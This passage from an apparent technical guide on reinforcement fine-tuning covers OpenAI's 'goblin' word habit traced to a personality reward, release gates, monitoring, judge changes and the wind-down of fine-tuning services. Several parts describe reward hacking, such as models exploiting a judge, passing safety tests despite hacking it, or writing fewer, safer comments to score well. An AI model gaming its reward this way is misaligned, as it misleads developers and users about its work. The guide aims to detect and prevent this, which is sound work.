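Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, but mentions of these creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

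OpenAI found the source of the "goblin" mentions by breaking them down by the personality users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI does not say whether a language model supplied this reward.

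Any developer who saves rollouts and their scores can make the same comparison. But the comparison can't prove that the word "goblin" itself raised the reward, since answers that mention goblins may also be more playful, which the reward was meant to encourage. A developer could check by replacing the word in each answer and scoring the answer again.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for that personality, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI suggests that reusing the model's answers as supervised fine-tuning examples may have reinforced the habit, and it found many such mentions in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

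OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the habit remained. Employees noticed it as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to suppress it. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, *Wired* reported on the instruction before OpenAI explained it.

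Here, hands-on testing caught the fault and led to a quick correction. But the case also shows that a prompt can hide a trained habit without removing it. This gives developers using RFT a reason to test the new model on requests outside the training task, and to check its answers for tricks before using them to train another model.

### Gates before release

These cases and the earlier projects suggest six checks, which a developer can treat as gates and carry out in order.

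1. **Choose the checkpoint on measures that the training judge did not supply.** A second measure from the run can narrow the choice to a few candidates, as described for monitoring.

2. **Compare the candidate with the alternatives.** These include the untrained model, the same model with the best available prompt, and the version now in use. Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, describes a cycle in which a team compares each candidate with the running version and, if it releases the candidate, uses that as the next baseline. Small losses can build up this way. If a test can't detect a loss of 1 point, five releases could lose 5 points without any comparison showing it. Keeping the original baseline in every comparison avoids this.

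3. **Ask experts to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.** If they judge 100 pairs, one model must win at least 61 to show a preference at the usual 5% level. That is a demanding test for a modest improvement. If experts truly prefer the new model 60% of the time, 100 pairs will show it less than half the time, and about 200 are needed to show it four times out of five. Reviewers should also be able to report anything that seems wrong, and the team should decide in advance who must investigate such reports.

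4. **Run safety tests.** OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harmful output, including hate, threats, sexual content, violence, propaganda, instructions for self-harm and illicit acts, and sensitive data. Each category has a pass threshold, and the company blocks deployment if too many examples fail. None of the categories covers flattery, missed faults in a contract or incorrect medical answers, so a model that has hacked its judge could pass them all. OpenAI tells developers to run their own tests as well.

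5. **Release the model to a small share of users.** The measures should include outcomes that played no part in the reward. For contract review, a team could count how often lawyers have to add a fault that the model missed.

6. **Write down the conditions for rollback before the release.** The team should specify the measures, the limits and the person who can order a rollback. It should also keep the old version available and practise switching back to it.

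The fifth gate can take longer than developers expect. Suppose lawyers have to add a fault that the old model missed in 20% of its reviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% with the new model, developers need about 290 reviews from each version. At 50 reviews per version per week, that takes almost six weeks, so a trial of a few days can reveal only severe problems.

Checking the results repeatedly also increases the risk of a false alarm. If the two versions are equally good and the team tests for a difference ten times at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. This risk may be acceptable if switching back is easy and users could be harmed while the team waits for more evidence. The team can then investigate with the old version running.

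### Checks after release

People need to keep reading samples of the model's answers after release, because users may ask for things that the tests did not cover. A random sample contains few examples from rare categories. If 4% of the clauses in a company's contracts concern data protection, a random sample of 200 clauses will include only about eight about data protection.

The team could instead take 40 examples a week from each of five clause types, which requires the same effort and gives 160 of each type after four weeks. To estimate the overall error rate, it would weight each type's result by that type's share of real work. Separate results for each clause type would also help detect losses that overall scores hide, such as the one Yue and Vance found.

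Lawyers can't tell what the model left out by reading only its comments. For some of the sampled contracts, they should therefore list the faults themselves before seeing the model's review. This takes more time, but it is the most direct way to detect a model that has learned to write fewer and safer comments.

Microsoft now sells a tool that looks for recurring failures in an agent's production records, and Brady reports that a feature for adding human ratings to these records is in preview. But someone has to decide what counts as a failure. OpenAI had plenty of production data while the use of "goblin" was rising, but measured the rise only after a researcher asked about it.

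Many teams also use a judge to score production answers, and that judge can change. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a fix on 25 September 2026 that could affect such a judge. The fix corrected a fault that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI also offers a model name, "chat-latest", which points to whatever version ChatGPT currently uses. A judge called by that name can change without any action by the developer, so a fixed version is safer.

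When the judge's model or prompt changes, the team should repeat the tests it ran before training, including agreement with experts, false positives on known tricks, and rejected good answers by category. It should also have the old and new judges score the same few hundred saved answers. If the old judge gives them an average of 4.2 and the new one 3.9, a 0.3 drop in scores on the day of the switch probably comes from the judge.

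A newer judge may not support the old scoring method. According to the changelog, GPT-6 Astra does not provide output token probabilities. A team that uses these probabilities to avoid tied scores, as Liu and colleagues did, would have to change how it scores answers before switching to Astra.

### When the provider closes the service

A rollback plan works only if the earlier model is still available, and a provider can retire it. OpenAI announced on 7 May 2026 that it was winding down its fine-tuning service. The table combines the dates from the August and November versions of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

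| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions |
| 30 November 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of the Evals platform |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can't start new training jobs |
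| 14 January 2027 | Scheduled shutdown of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their "mini" versions and all models fine-tuned from them |

A fine-tuned model lasts only as long as its base model, and o4-mini was the only model that OpenAI's guide listed for RFT. An RFT model trained on the day of the announcement would therefore have run for at most 169 days before the scheduled shutdown.

OpenAI probably shut down o4-mini on 23 October, as scheduled. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era* ("End of an era"), reports that OpenAI turned off old versions of GPT-4 and o1 that day, and by November OpenAI no longer listed o4-mini among the models awaiting retirement. If o4-mini was shut down on schedule, OpenAI's RFT customers lost their trained models about 11 weeks before the deadline for new training jobs.

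The judge model can also be retired. OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both. GPT-4o is the judge in OpenAI's guide to RFT, and GPT-4.1 is the judge in its medical tutorial and in HealthBench. A team that uses either model for monitoring needs to compare it with its replacement before the retirement date, because afterwards the old judge can no longer score new answers through the standard service.

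Notice periods may be short. OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, three months before the shutdown. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless there are safety or compliance concerns, and its page gives no reason for the shorter notice. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

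Records can disappear as well. OpenAI's service stored each job's validation prompts, answers and scores on the Evals platform, which became read-only on 31 October. Developers on any service should keep their own copies, along with the training data, the judge's prompt and the experts' ratings. They can use these records to train a different model, but they will have to measure a new baseline and repeat the audit for loopholes, because the new model will behave differently.

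### Services that still offer judge-based training

Microsoft Foundry is the closest alternative for OpenAI's former customers. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed o4-mini as generally available for RFT and GPT-5 as available by invitation, and it included language models as a possible source of reward. Microsoft had added GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions as judges in April. On 24 November, it opened a public preview of "Programmed Training", in which developers write the training loop themselves and Microsoft runs the hardware. Developers can presumably call a judge from that loop.

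Retirement dates can differ between providers, even for the same model. Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027, 11 weeks longer than OpenAI plans to. Before starting a project, a developer should ask the provider how long it will support both the base model and the judge.

AWS offers RFT with a judge for its Nova models, and Fireworks AI offers it for models with downloadable weights. A team that stores the weights of both the trained model and the judge can run them elsewhere if the service closes. It can also return to an earlier version of the model and score its answers with the original judge, although it then has to pay for the hardware and maintain the system itself.
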